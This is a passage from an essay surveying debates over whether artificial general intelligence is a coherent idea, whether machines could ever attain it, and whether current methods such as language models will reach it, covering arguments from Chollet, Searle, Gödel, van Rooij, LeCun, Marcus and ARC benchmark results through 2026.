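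Chollet thought that developers could make a system skilled at particular tasks by giving it enough training data, so he defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. Two students with the same exam mark are not equally quick learners if one studied for a week and the other for ten years. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of results on the puzzles Chollet designed, finds that systems with similar accuracy can differ in efficiency by a factor of more than a thousand. Goldfeder and colleagues say Chollet's definition is the closest to their own, and they object mainly to calling this kind of intelligence general.

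Morris and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, attach percentiles to their five levels. "Competent" AGI would match the median skilled adult on most tasks, "Expert" the 90th percentile and "Virtuoso" the 99th, while "Superhuman" AGI would outperform everyone. The argument about dividing energy among infinitely many tasks does not apply to this definition, because it covers a wide range of tasks rather than infinitely many. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel make a fairer objection in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), which proposes several degrees of generality. As *Defining AI Agents* (2026) explains, they object that Morris and colleagues allow only two, narrow and general.

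Hendrycks and colleagues define AGI as an AI that can "match or exceed the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a ...". They took ten areas from a leading theory of human mental abilities, including reasoning, vision and memory, and weighted them equally. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5, released in 2025, scored 57%. GPT-5 got full marks in mathematics and in reading and writing, but zero for storing new long-term memories. The co-authors include Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of large language models, and Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of the neural networks behind them, so people with quite different views of the technology can agree on what would count as AGI.

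The equal weights are a choice, as Hendrycks and colleagues admit. If memory storage counted for 20% of the score and the other nine areas shared the rest, GPT-5's score would fall from 57% to about 51%. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) argues more generally that "human-level" has no precise meaning until someone specifies which humans, which tasks and what resources. Different choices lead to different verdicts. In 2023 a research team said that GPT-4 showed "sparks" of AGI. According to *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), critics largely agreed with the team about what the model had done but disagreed about whether it counted as general intelligence.

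Yet a system with full marks in all ten areas would score 100% under any weighting. Similarly, people who disagree about where baldness begins can still agree that a man with no hair is bald. The vagueness of "AGI" is a serious problem when deciding whether a mediocre system qualifies, or predicting the year one will, but it matters much less for a system that outperforms every human at every mental task.

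The remaining charge, inconsistency, is an objection to a label. A general hospital does not treat every conceivable illness, and Goertzel, who popularised "AGI", never took "general" literally. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) observes that people in the AI debate have largely ignored what psychologists mean by the word when they study human intelligence. Psychologists use "general" to refer to the tendency of people who do well on one mental test to do well on others. People can show this tendency even if they are hopeless at most of the tasks a mathematician could define.

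Goldfeder and colleagues expect to be accused of quibbling about semantics. They answer that semantics matter a great deal when a field is choosing its goal, because researchers who mistake human ability for generality may settle for imitating humans. This worry is sensible, but it concerns what researchers should try to build.

### AGI as a goal for research

In *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025) also object to the goal, for different reasons. Their main complaint is that the shared term "AGI" hides disagreement about what it means. OpenAI's charter defines it in terms of outperforming humans at economically valuable work, while the company's agreement with Microsoft reportedly set the threshold at systems that can generate $100 billion in profits. They also count eight meanings of "generality" in machine learning, including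 the variety of tasks a system performs, the variety of data it accepts, and its performance on data unlike those it trained on.

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues think the vagueness of general intelligence as a goal does practical harm. Researchers can interpret almost any result as progress towards it, which makes their claims hard to refute. Companies can put off deciding what a tool is for by advertising it as general. The field can adopt a goal with little scientific or social merit because of money or luck, and the people whom a system will affect have no say in choosing the goal. They want the field to pursue many specific goals and to consult more disciplines and communities about them.

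A defender of AGI could reply that better definitions would solve most of these problems. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues credit Morris and colleagues with a serious attempt, and cannot rule out that such efforts will succeed. But they doubt it, partly because the term would keep its utopian and dystopian associations however carefully someone defined it.

The objections that Blili-Hamelin and colleagues raise also apply to Goldfeder and colleagues, who would replace artificial general intelligence with another guiding goal, Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence. This goal covers tasks outside the human domain only if they have "utility", which Goldfeder and colleagues leave undefined. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues think the hard part is deciding what is useful, and to whom. The missing definition also affects measurement. Goldfeder and colleagues would measure their kind of intelligence by how fast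 a system learns new tasks, which requires choosing the tasks first, yet they reject other definitions for needing an endless list of tasks.

It is unclear how many machine learning researchers agree with these arguments, since none of the large surveys asked whether AGI is a coherent idea. The 51% who told the UCL team in 2024 that AGI is inevitable presumably considered the term meaningful. Publication is weak evidence of support. The International Conference on Machine Learning, one of the field's main conferences, published the paper by Blili-Hamelin and colleagues in 2025, but in 2024 it published both the levels proposed by Morris and colleagues and the reply to the no free lunch theorem by Goldblum and colleagues.

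### What follows for superhuman AI

Even if everyone accepted the argument and stopped using the term AGI, the goal that Goldfeder and colleagues propose would still be superhuman performance, including on useful tasks that humans cannot do at all. This makes it more ambitious than most definitions of AGI. Hendrycks and colleagues, for instance, require only the abilities of an educated adult and treat superintelligence as a separate idea.

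The claim that people are specialists, if anything, makes superhuman AI easier to believe in. If the best human chess player is bad at chess, there is a lot of room above human ability, and the same may be true of mathematics or engineering.

The argument does give some reason to doubt that a single system will be the best at everything. Goldfeder and colleagues expect a specialist to beat any AI that has to both predict protein structures and fold laundry, and they cite AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's protein-structure program, as an example of what concentrating on one task can achieve. But they allow that a broad system might keep up by sending each task to a specialised part of itself, as some large models already do. A user could hardly tell a hundred superhuman specialists behind one interface from a superhuman generalist.

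Some of the most important possible consequences of AI do not depend on generality. Hendrycks and colleagues define "recursive AI" as AI that can carry out all of AI research and development without people, and they say it could arrive before or after AGI. Good's argument for an intelligence explosion requires only a machine that is better than people at designing machines. It would apply equally to a specialist system that could do this but could not drive a car.

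LeCun doubts that AGI is near because he thinks language models are the wrong method, and he does not fear superintelligence because he thinks an intelligent system need not want to dominate anyone. He could be right about both even if general intelligence is a coherent idea.

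## Arguments that machines cannot have it in principle

Someone can accept that general intelligence is a coherent idea and still hold that no machine could have it. Some critics say that a machine would never understand or experience anything, however well it behaved. Others say that machines will never do some of the things people do. If AGI means matching people at intellectual tasks, only the second objection could rule it out.

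### The Chinese room

The philosopher John Searle published the best-known argument about understanding in 1980. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a room with a rulebook written in English. People outside pass him questions in Chinese. He looks up the shapes, follows the rules and passes back other shapes, and his answers are so good that the people outside take him for a native speaker. Searle's reasoning has four steps:

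1. A computer program only manipulates symbols according to their shape.
2. A mind has thoughts that are about something.
3. Manipulating symbols by shape is not enough to give them meaning, since the man follows every rule and still understands no Chinese.
4. Running a program is therefore never enough to produce a mind.

The usual reply is that the man is only one part of the system, like the processor in a computer, and that the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rulebook and work outdoors. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese. His opponents say that the memorised program might understand Chinese even if the man does not, and that nobody has reliable intuitions about a person who has memorised such a large rulebook. Philosophers have not settled the matter.

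Engineers do not need to settle whether Searle's room understands Chinese, because his example assumes that the room gives perfect answers. Software that files correct tax returns, explains them to inspectors and adapts when the law changes would give a company what it wanted, whether or not anything in the computer understands tax. Segessenmann and Stadelmann (2026), in *AI*, propose defining AI as the simulation of behaviour usually associated with human intelligence. Under that definition, Searle's conclusion does not prevent anyone from building AI. It could still matter a great deal for other questions, such as whether a machine can suffer.

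Critics sometimes argue that machines will fail at difficult work because they do not understand it. This follows only if the work requires understanding. The Chinese room can't show that it does, because the man in the room does the work perfectly without understanding Chinese.

### Can text alone teach meaning?

The linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argue in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020) that a model trained only on text cannot learn meaning. They define meaning as the relation between the observable part of language, such as marks on a page, and what people use it to communicate. They call the observable part "form", and argue that text gives a model form without that relation. Their claim is about performance as well as understanding.

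They illustrate this with an octopus that taps an undersea cable between two people stranded on different islands. It learns the patterns in their messages well enough to impersonate one of them in small talk. Then a bear attacks the other, who asks how to make a weapon out of sticks. The octopus has never encountered a bear or a stick, so it has no useful advice.

Guerzhoy (2026), in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, distinguishes two arguments here. The first is the conceptual argument that training on form "cannot in principle lead to learning of meaning", however good the output. The second is a prediction that models without experience of the world will get the world wrong. Bender and Koller tested GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, on the prompt "Three plus five equals". It completed the prompt incorrectly, and they argued that no model trained purely on text could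 solve the problem. But GPT-3, a larger model of the same type, could do simple sums.

This failure does not refute the conceptual argument, because Bender and Koller can say that GPT-3 got the sum right without knowing what three is. But an argument compatible with any output gives users no prediction to check. Bender and Koller also allowed that a model might learn meaning from images, or from code paired with its expected results, and many current models train on both.

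*What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) surveyed specialists in natural language processing in May and June 2022, before ChatGPT was released, and found them split almost exactly in half on whether language models understand language. The survey doesn't show whether Bender and Koller's argument was the reason so many doubted it.

### Gödel's theorem

The argument from Gödel's theorem does set a limit on performance, at least in mathematics. The philosopher John Lucas published it in 1961, and the physicist Roger Penrose later developed it in *The Emperor's New Mind*. Gödel had shown that for any consistent system of axioms and rules that a computer could apply and that is strong enough for arithmetic, there is a sentence that amounts to "this system cannot prove this sentence". If the system proved the sentence, it could also verify that the proof exists,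 and would contradict itself. A consistent system therefore cannot prove the sentence, so the sentence is true.

Against Professional Philosophy's *Mind, Mechanism, and Materialism* (2025) sets out Lucas's argument. If a human mind is equivalent to some formal system M, then there is a true sentence, G(M), that M cannot prove. People can recognise that G(M) is true, so the mind can do something that M cannot. Since M could be any formal system, Lucas concludes that the mind is not a computational system.

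The weak step is the claim that people can recognise that G(M) is true. A mathematician can show that if M is consistent, then G(M) is true, and M can prove that too. To conclude that G(M) is true, the mathematician has to know that M is consistent. But M is supposed to be a complete description of the mathematician's own reasoning, and nobody could inspect such a description and be certain it contains no contradiction. Good mathematicians have been wrong about much simpler systems. Gottlob Frege spent years deriving arithmetic from a short list of axioms before Bertrand Russell found a contradiction in them in 1902.

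Gödel drew a weaker conclusion, that either the mind surpasses every machine or there are mathematical problems that people can never solve. His theorem also doesn't apply to a machine that sometimes makes mistakes, as mathematicians do, and it didn't prevent AI systems in 2026 from proving theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades. Guerzhoy notes that even Penrose allows that thought may be some kind of computational process, though not one that a Turing machine could carry out. Penrose's argument therefore wouldn't rule out an artificial device that used the same process.

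### Know-how and relevance

Hubert Dreyfus, another philosopher, argued in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972) that AI researchers had misunderstood skill. Experienced drivers can see when to brake without consulting rules, and Dreyfus thought they could do so only because they have bodies, needs and a lifetime of practical experience. He argued that a computer has only explicit rules and facts stripped of context, so it would fail wherever people rely on know-how.

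Dreyfus's argument was a good criticism of the symbolic AI of his time. It fits neural networks less well, because they adjust to examples, much as he thought learners do. He later took neural networks more seriously, but doubted that a network without human needs and a human body would generalise as people do. This objection is about the experience a machine needs, which engineers can try to provide with cameras, robot arms and practice. It is also stronger against a robot nurse than against a system that only does intellectual work.

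The philosopher Jerry Fodor thought that deciding what is relevant was a computational problem. Almost any belief might bear on almost any decision. Someone choosing a route to work might need to remember a strike, a burst pipe or a colleague's birthday, and checking every belief each time would take far too long. AI researchers call a version of this difficulty the frame problem, and it is computationally intractable in general. However, Guerzhoy points out that nobody claims people always solve it. A machine that used shortcuts and overlooked relevant beliefs about as often as people do would still match them.

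### The proof that learning is intractable

The most detailed argument of this type uses the mathematics of computer science. In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) accept that human thought is, or can be understood as, computation, so they think a machine with human-level cognition is possible in principle. But they say they have proved that training on data cannot produce one in practice, whatever the learning method, including methods not yet invented.

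Their proof concerns intractability. A problem is tractable if some algorithm solves it in time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size n, such as n². For a problem of size 60, an algorithm that needs n² steps takes 3,600, while one that needs 2<sup>n</sup> steps takes about a billion billion.

Van Rooij and colleagues imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who works under ideal conditions. Her data have no errors, she can draw as many samples as she has time for, and a suitable program definitely exists. Each sample pairs a situation *s*, written as a string of *n* bits, with a behaviour *b* that a person might show in it. The samples come from a distribution D. For each situation, B<sub>s</sub> is the set of humanlike behaviours, and B is the set of all possible behaviours. Dr. Ingenia has to find a program A, no longer than some limit K, for which

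Pr<sub>s∼D</sub>[A(s) ∈ B<sub>s</sub>] ≥ |B<sub>s</sub>| / |B| + ε(n)

The left side is the probability that the program's behaviour is humanlike. The fraction on the right is the success rate of random choice. If 10 out of 1,000 possible behaviours are humanlike in every situation, random choice succeeds 1% of the time, and the program has to do better by a margin of ε(n). The margin can be tiny and can shrink as situations become more complex, but no faster than 1 over some fixed power of *n*. Dr. Ingenia's own probability of success only has to meet the same condition.

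Van Rooij and colleagues call this problem AI-by-Learning. They prove that it is intractable by contradiction:

1. Suppose that some method solves AI-by-Learning in a tractable amount of time.
2. Take another problem, Perfect-vs-Chance. It supplies samples of inputs labelled 0 or 1 and a promise that either a small, efficient program predicts every label or no small program does noticeably better than guessing. The task is to say which. Shuichi Hirahara showed in 2022 that this is intractable.
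3. Give these samples to the learning method as if they were situations and behaviours, then test the program it produces on new samples. If a perfect program exists, the method should find one that beats guessing. If none exists, it cannot.
4. Repeating this enough times would solve Perfect-vs-Chance quickly, which is impossible, so the learning method cannot exist.

Like most such results, the proof depends on assumptions about hard problems, related to P ≠ NP, that computer scientists widely believe but have not proved. Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI built in the next few decades is astronomically unlikely to resemble a human mind. They call such systems "decoys" and say that, however impressive the systems look, their errors must be enormous.

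### What the distribution contains

In *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, Guerzhoy (2024) argues that the proof changes the meaning of D partway through, from the distribution of human behaviour to whatever distribution Perfect-vs-Chance supplies in step 3. A method that learns human behaviour need not work on samples from the second distribution, so its failure on them creates no contradiction.

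The proof works if Dr. Ingenia's method has to cope with every distribution that a fast process can generate, but then it shows only that some rules that are quick to compute cannot be learned efficiently from examples. Computer scientists have known this since the 1980s. Cryptographic hash functions, which scramble data so that nobody can recover the original, are quick to compute, but their output is designed to look random. Human behaviour is much more orderly. People's chess moves, for example, obey the rules of chess. Like the no free lunch theorem, the proof concerns arbitrary problems, so it provides little evidence about the problems people actually face.

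Guerzhoy shows that the proof is flawed by replacing human behaviour with the labels in ImageNet, a collection of photographs. The otherwise unchanged proof would then show that learning to classify those photographs is intractable, although neural networks learned to do so in 2012. It would also rule out learning to tell dark images from bright ones.

The underlying mistake is to confuse the hardest cases of a problem with the case at hand. An intractability proof shows that no efficient method solves every case, but not which cases are hard or whether they are common. Deciding whether a list of logical conditions can all be true together is intractable in general, if P ≠ NP, but easy when each condition involves only two variables. *A Critique of Yudkowsky's Protein Folding Heuristic* notes that protein folding is also intractable in general under standard simplifications, but that what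 matters is the restricted set of proteins that life uses. *Respect the P v NP Problem* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, observes that AI and other advances are bringing most of the benefits that P = NP would bring, while encryption remains unbroken.

Van Rooij and colleagues claim that their result is a reliable lower bound because real engineers have a harder job than Dr. Ingenia, who works under idealised conditions. Guerzhoy replies that these conditions make her job easier in some respects but harder in another, since she must learn from arbitrary distributions, and that the result is therefore not a bound on the real task.

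Van Rooij and colleagues say that existing systems fail to meet even the low standard in their theorem, which is to do slightly better than chance. But GPT-2 chose among about 50,000 word fragments, so random choice would have matched a human writer's next fragment about once in 50,000 attempts, and GPT-2 did vastly better. A defender can correctly answer that the theorem concerns what happens as complexity grows, so success on short passages does not refute it. But then the theorem doesn't specify the level of complexity at which real systems should begin to fail. Van Rooij and colleagues add that anyone who finds an AI very humanlike has not tested it critically enough, so it is hard to imagine a test result that they would accept as evidence against them.

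### Could someone repair the proof?

A repaired proof would have to show that human behaviour contains something intractable to learn. One possible argument is that people can carry out any algorithm with pencil and paper, so a complete record of their behaviour would include the results of algorithms that are impossible to learn from examples. Guerzhoy replies that learning may become much easier if the record includes the intermediate steps people write down, and that the algorithms people actually carry out may already exist as computer code, which a model could also learn from. A model still couldn't predict messages encrypted with a secret key, but people can't do that either.

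Guerzhoy does not claim to have shown that learning human behaviour is tractable. A learner's built-in assumptions may or may not suit the task, and nobody has proved whether good enough ones exist.

In his later paper, Guerzhoy also points out that physical processes on Earth produced creatures that use language. If no physical process could do this in a feasible time, he argues, then either P = NP or people exist through an exponentially unlikely accident. This is a strong reply to the claim that creating human-level minds is intractable by any route. It is weaker against van Rooij and colleagues, because evolution did not have to imitate samples of existing human behaviour.

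AI systems do not have to imitate people. Chess programs beat people with moves that no person would choose, and a company that wants a bridge designed doesn't mind if the process differs from a human engineer's. Even a correct proof that machines cannot behave like humans would leave open whether they could do all of people's work by other means.

### How researchers have responded

There is little direct evidence of how machine learning researchers have received these arguments. The paper by van Rooij and colleagues, which appeared online in September 2024, has 24 citations in Scopus, a database of academic publications, according to the University of Bristol's research website. The count does not show how many came from machine learning or agreed with the proof. Guerzhoy, who works in engineering at the University of Toronto, published his rebuttal in the cognitive science journal that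 published the proof, and presented his later paper at a philosophy workshop at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning.

Some AI researchers find such arguments convincing. Landgrebe and Smith argue in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* that human-level AI is impossible. In an endorsement for the book that also mentions Searle and Penrose, Walid Saba, an AI researcher then at Northeastern University, called it "perhaps the strongest argument ever made against strong AI". The endorsement is evidence of one researcher's opinion, not the field's.

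Researchers' most common objections in discussions of AI risk do not seem to include the claim that machines will never have general intelligence. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, used a language model to extract the main objections from 42 of Vael Gates's interviews with AI researchers and turned the top nine into survey statements. The impossibility of AGI is not among them. The closest statements are that AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about, which 42% of his 111 respondents agreed with, and that existing machine learning methods can produce AGI, which only 27% agreed with. But the interviews were about danger, so people who think AGI is impossible may have raised other points. The list also doesn't show how many interviewees said "never".

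Another statement in Field's survey bears on Searle's argument. About 57% of respondents agreed that some AIs, now or in the future, may have a welfare of their own that people should care about, while 21% disagreed. Most of those who agreed presumably do not rule out that a machine could have a mind. But only about one in ten of the people Field invited took part, and 9% of those who did were AI safety researchers, who agreed more strongly than the rest.

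Researchers have practical reasons to set these arguments aside, though those reasons do not refute Searle. His conclusion would not change how anyone trains or tests a model, so a researcher can spend a career improving models without forming an opinion on whether they understand anything. Dreyfus criticized hand-written rules that most of the field no longer relies on, and Bender and Koller's arithmetic example failed.

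Guerzhoy finds that even the arguments that can be made mathematically precise are far from proof, usually because cognitive scientists cannot yet define the human abilities in question or because the mathematics covers only the worst case. He also finds that surprisingly many of these arguments, including some that sound like claims about every possible machine, depend on whether language models can learn human-level language from a feasible amount of data.

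## The argument that present methods will not reach it

Far more researchers doubt that present methods will lead to AGI than believe that no machine could ever reach it. About three quarters of respondents to AAAI's survey doubted that scaling up current approaches would yield AGI. Yann LeCun said in May 2025 that "just scaling up LLMs" would never produce human-level AI (*AMI not AGI?*, Language Log blog). But he also says, in a conversation published as *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), that he has no doubt machines will eventually be as intelligent as humans in all domains.

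Critics of present methods make several separate complaints. They say that long chains of reasoning accumulate mistakes, and that networks fail on unfamiliar problems, need too much training to pick up a new skill, stop learning when training ends, and have no model of the world. A developer could fix one of these problems without fixing the others, and the results of 2026 have weakened some of the complaints far more than others.

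### Errors that multiply

A language model writes its answer one word fragment at a time, and each fragment joins the text from which the model predicts the next. In talks in 2023, LeCun argued that this makes long answers hopeless. Suppose each step has a probability *e* of taking the answer off course for good. An answer of *n* steps is then correct with probability

P(correct) = (1 − e)<sup>n</sup>

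If each step has a 1% chance of error, a ten-step answer is right about 90% of the time, and a 500-step answer about 0.7% of the time (0.99<sup>500</sup>). LeCun concluded that nobody could fix the problem without a major redesign.

The argument depends on the assumption that every mistake is final. Someone who writes a wrong figure on line 40 of a budget may notice on line 60 that the totals disagree, and go back to fix it. If a model makes an error on 1% of steps but catches and repairs 99% of those errors, one step in 10,000 does lasting damage, and the chance of completing 500 steps without any is 0.9999<sup>500</sup>, or about 95%.

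| Share of errors repaired | Success over 500 steps | Success over 5,000 steps |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.7% | Practically zero |
| 50% | 8% | Practically zero |
| 90% | 61% | 0.7% |
| 99% | 95% | 61% |

The last column shows that part of LeCun's point still holds. Correcting errors delays the exponential decline but doesn't prevent it, so a model that is reliable over an afternoon of work may still fail over a month of it. But the same arithmetic applies to people, who finish very long projects because they check their work.

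The formula also treats errors as independent. Suppose a model makes no mistakes on 95% of tasks and gets a fifth of the steps wrong on the rest. Its average error rate is still 1%, yet it completes 95% of its tasks without needing to correct any errors.

The practical question is how often a model can recognize its own mistakes. A programming agent can run its code, read the error message and try again, but an agent that has emailed a confidential file to the wrong client can't undo it, even if it notices immediately. LeCun accepts that search helps. He described systems in which a language model produces many candidate answers and a second network picks the best, but he called these "no longer pure LLMs".

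### Apple's puzzles

The best-known experiment on long reasoning comes from *The Illusion of Thinking*, which Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple published in June 2025. They gave models four kinds of puzzle whose difficulty they could raise step by step, and used simulators to check every move. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. A stack of *n* disks takes at least 2<sup>n</sup> − 1 moves, so three disks take at least 7 and ten take at least 1,023.

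"The Illusion of Thinking" compared models that write out long reasoning before answering with versions that answer directly. The direct versions did as well or better on easy puzzles, the reasoning models did better on moderately hard ones, and both solved almost none of the hardest. As the puzzles neared the difficulty at which the reasoning models failed, those models began to write less reasoning, although they had room for more. Giving them the procedure for solving the Tower of Hanoi made little difference.

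Critics of language models took this as proof that the reasoning was fake. Alex Lawsen replied within days in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, with Anthropic's model Claude Opus as co-author. He pointed out that some of the river-crossing puzzles had no solution, and that Apple had marked the models down for not solving them. The longest Hanoi solutions would not have fitted within the models' output limits. When he asked for a short program that prints the moves, models handled fifteen disks. Lawsen later said he had written the piece partly as a joke and that it contained mistakes.

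Lack of space cannot explain every failure, since the models began to fail at around eight disks, and the 255 moves needed for eight disks fit easily. In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela and colleagues (2025) repeated two of the puzzles. They found that models still had trouble at around eight disks even when they could work in stages, but solved very large river-crossing puzzles when tested only on solvable ones.

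By LeCun's formula, a model that gets each move right 99% of the time would complete five disks 73% of the time, eight disks 8% of the time and ten disks almost never. The collapse in the score could therefore come from a small, steady error rate. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) tested a way to prevent such errors. Their system asked a small language model for one move at a time, repeated each request, and accepted an answer only when it led the vote by a set margin. It completed twenty disks, more than a million moves, without an error, which showed that errors need not compound. The researchers supplied the strategy, so this tested execution rather than planning, and voting would not remove a mistake that the model makes every time.

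### Unfamiliar problems

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, has argued since the 1990s that neural networks do well on problems like those they were trained on and badly on others. In his original demonstration, he trained a simple network to copy binary numbers, so that 1010 gave 1010, but used only even numbers, which all end in 0. The network copied new even numbers correctly, but when he gave it the odd number 1111, it output 1110.

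People who see the same examples assume that the rule is "copy everything", but the network did not learn this rule. Its last input was 0 in every training example, so training never adjusted the connections leading from that input, and the last output learned to stay at 0. Marcus concluded that a system needs symbols and variables, like those used in algebra and ordinary programming, to apply a rule to cases unlike any it has seen.

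LeCun makes a similar complaint about chatbots. Developers pay experts to write model answers to common questions, but the possible questions are endless, and a model that seemed brilliant "suddenly looks totally stupid" when someone words a basic question in an unexpected way.

Developers have mostly responded by training on a wider range of examples. A network that had also seen odd numbers in training would have copied 1111. This approach works surprisingly well, but it makes Marcus's claim harder to test, because nobody outside the companies knows exactly what the models trained on. If a model succeeds, a critic can say that something similar must have been in the data. A fair test needs problems that the critic agrees are new before anyone sees the score.

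### Learning a new skill

In 2019 François Chollet, who defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring new skills, set out to write problems that test for it. Each of his ARC puzzles shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the same hidden rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second. The rule might be to fill every enclosed area with yellow. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The puzzles rely on things almost everybody knows, such as counting and symmetry, so stored facts are of little use.

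A second, harder set, ARC-AGI-2, followed in 2025. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the technical report on that year's competition, credits most of the progress to "refinement loops", in which a program proposes a solution, checks it against the examples and improves it. ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaced the grids with small games without instructions, so the player has to find out what the controls do and what counts as winning. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) notes that people can solve all of them.

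| Test | When | System | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ARC-AGI-2, private set | Late 2025 | Best competition entry | 24% |
| ARC-AGI-2, private set | December 2026 | Best competition entry | 91.25% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | Spring 2026 | GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 | Below 1% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% standard, 99.9% with adapter |
| ARC-AGI-3 | December 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% standard, 100% with adapter |
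| ARC-AGI-3 | December 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% standard |

The late 2025 figure comes from ARC Prize, the spring figure from The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors*, and the December figures from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*. "Standard" means the foundation's own harness, in which a model can carry forward only the notes it saves. The adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves.

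Scores below 1% in spring looked like excellent evidence for Chollet's view, but scores stayed that low for only about five months. Astra also used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. This is one measure of efficiency, and it matters because ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can.

The count does not settle the question of efficiency, because it starts when the game starts, and Chollet's complaint was about everything that comes before. If OpenAI trained Astra on thousands of similar games, then it had far more practice than a human tester who had rarely played a puzzle game, though the tester had spent decades moving objects around. A result reported by Faisal fits Chollet's view better. A network with only 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, scored 35.69% on the public ARC-AGI-2 leaderboard,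 evidently because of clever design rather than size.

Marcus was impressed by Astra, but in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026) he wrote that success on the test did not prove AGI, despite the test's name. He expected plenty of trouble with open-ended real-world tasks and called the robustness of the new ability "THE key question".

### Learning on the job

A new bookkeeper spends the first month asking where things are. By the sixth month she knows which supplier always sends invoices late and which manager's sums need checking, and she works faster without thinking about why. A language model's parameters normally stay fixed once its developers release it, so any information from its work since then must be supplied as text.

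Critics call the missing ability continual learning. In the test by Hendrycks and colleagues, GPT-5 scored zero for storing long-term memories, which reflected the same gap. Engineers work around it by having a model keep notes and by compaction, which replaces a long record with a shorter version so that the model can keep working.

These workarounds can matter a great deal. OpenAI could not understand why GPT-5.6 Sol, which had solved open problems in mathematics, did so poorly on simple puzzle games. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that OpenAI tripled the model's score by keeping its reasoning between moves and turning on compaction. In one game where no frontier model on the leaderboard had got past the first level, Sol completed all six. Its apparent inability to learn was partly due to losing its earlier reasoning.

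That is memory within a single game. Over months, notes may be enough for remembering facts, such as which supplier is late. They seem less promising for skills, just as a book is a poor way to learn to swim. Nobody has shown that more extensive notes wouldn't be enough, and developers can also retrain a model on its own experience, but retraining is slow and can damage what the model already does well. The results of 2026 bear less on this complaint than on any of the others.

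### A model of the world

LeCun's own main complaint is about world models, by which he means models that predict the next state of the world from its present state and an imagined action. Someone who imagines that bumping a table will spill the full glass on its edge is using one. A system with such a model can predict the results of different plans and pick one that leads to its goal, even in a situation it has never encountered. Without a world model, LeCun argues, the system has to rely on having been trained for every situation.

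LeCun gives a technical reason why applying the language-model method to visual data will not produce a world model. A language model can assign a probability to every possible next word fragment because there are only tens of thousands of them. A single grey image of 100 by 100 pixels, with 256 shades, has about 10<sup>24,082</sup> possible versions, so nobody can list a probability for each. Most of the detail is also unpredictable, like the exact pattern of ripples when a glass falls. LeCun wants networks that discard such detail and predict only an abstract summary, and he has designed the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA) to do this. *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reports that he left Meta to build world models at a start-up called AMI. He therefore now has a financial as well as a reputational stake in the argument.

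LeCun also often compares the amount of text on the internet with the amount of data a child takes in through sight. In an interview reported by the Chinese technology site IT Home in November 2026, he put nearly all public text on the internet at 20 to 30 trillion word fragments of about three bytes each, or roughly 100 terabytes. By his estimate, a four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours and has taken in about two megabytes a second through the optic nerve, or about 115 terabytes in total. Since a small child has seen about as much data as the largest models have read, he concludes that training on text alone will never reach human level.

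The arithmetic is right, but the number of bytes is a poor measure of how much there is to learn. A child staring at a wall for a minute takes in 120 megabytes and learns very little, while a few kilobytes of text can explain how vaccines work. Children born blind get none of this visual data and still develop human intelligence, though they do have touch, hearing and a body to move. LeCun's conclusion also does not cover models that train on images as well as text.

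Some evidence also suggests that language models build world models of a sort. ARC Prize found that Astra turned unfamiliar games into compact sets of logical rules, written in its own shorthand, and used them to track the game and plan moves. These rules describe in text how an action changes one state into the next, as a world model does. However, a turn-based game on a grid is much more orderly than a physical environment such as a kitchen, and LeCun's argument is mostly about physical environments.

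His alternative is making progress there, from a low base. Balestriero (2026), in *LeWAM*, describes a JEPA for controlling robots that succeeded on 89.7% of tasks involving contact with objects, against 28.6% for earlier JEPAs. On long-horizon tasks, success rose from 10.9% to 46.2%, still less than half. Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero (2026), in *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?*, prove that one version of the method recovers the hidden variables of a world, up to a linear transformation, if the world changes in certain regular ways.

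### LeCun and Balestriero's captions

*Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (Balestriero and LeCun, October 2026) attracted the most attention. It starts from a 2024 observation by other researchers about how neural networks represent their inputs. A network turns each input into a list of numbers, and similar lists mark inputs that the network treats as similar. As language models and image models grow, the things that have similar lists in one increasingly have similar lists in the other, although the language models are trained only on text and the image models only on images.

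Balestriero and LeCun trained a text network to assign similar numbers to two descriptions of the same scene. They call such pairs "good views". Ordinary next-word prediction pairs a passage with its continuation, which shares the writer's style and phrasing as well as the subject. They argue that a network wastes capacity on the style and phrasing.

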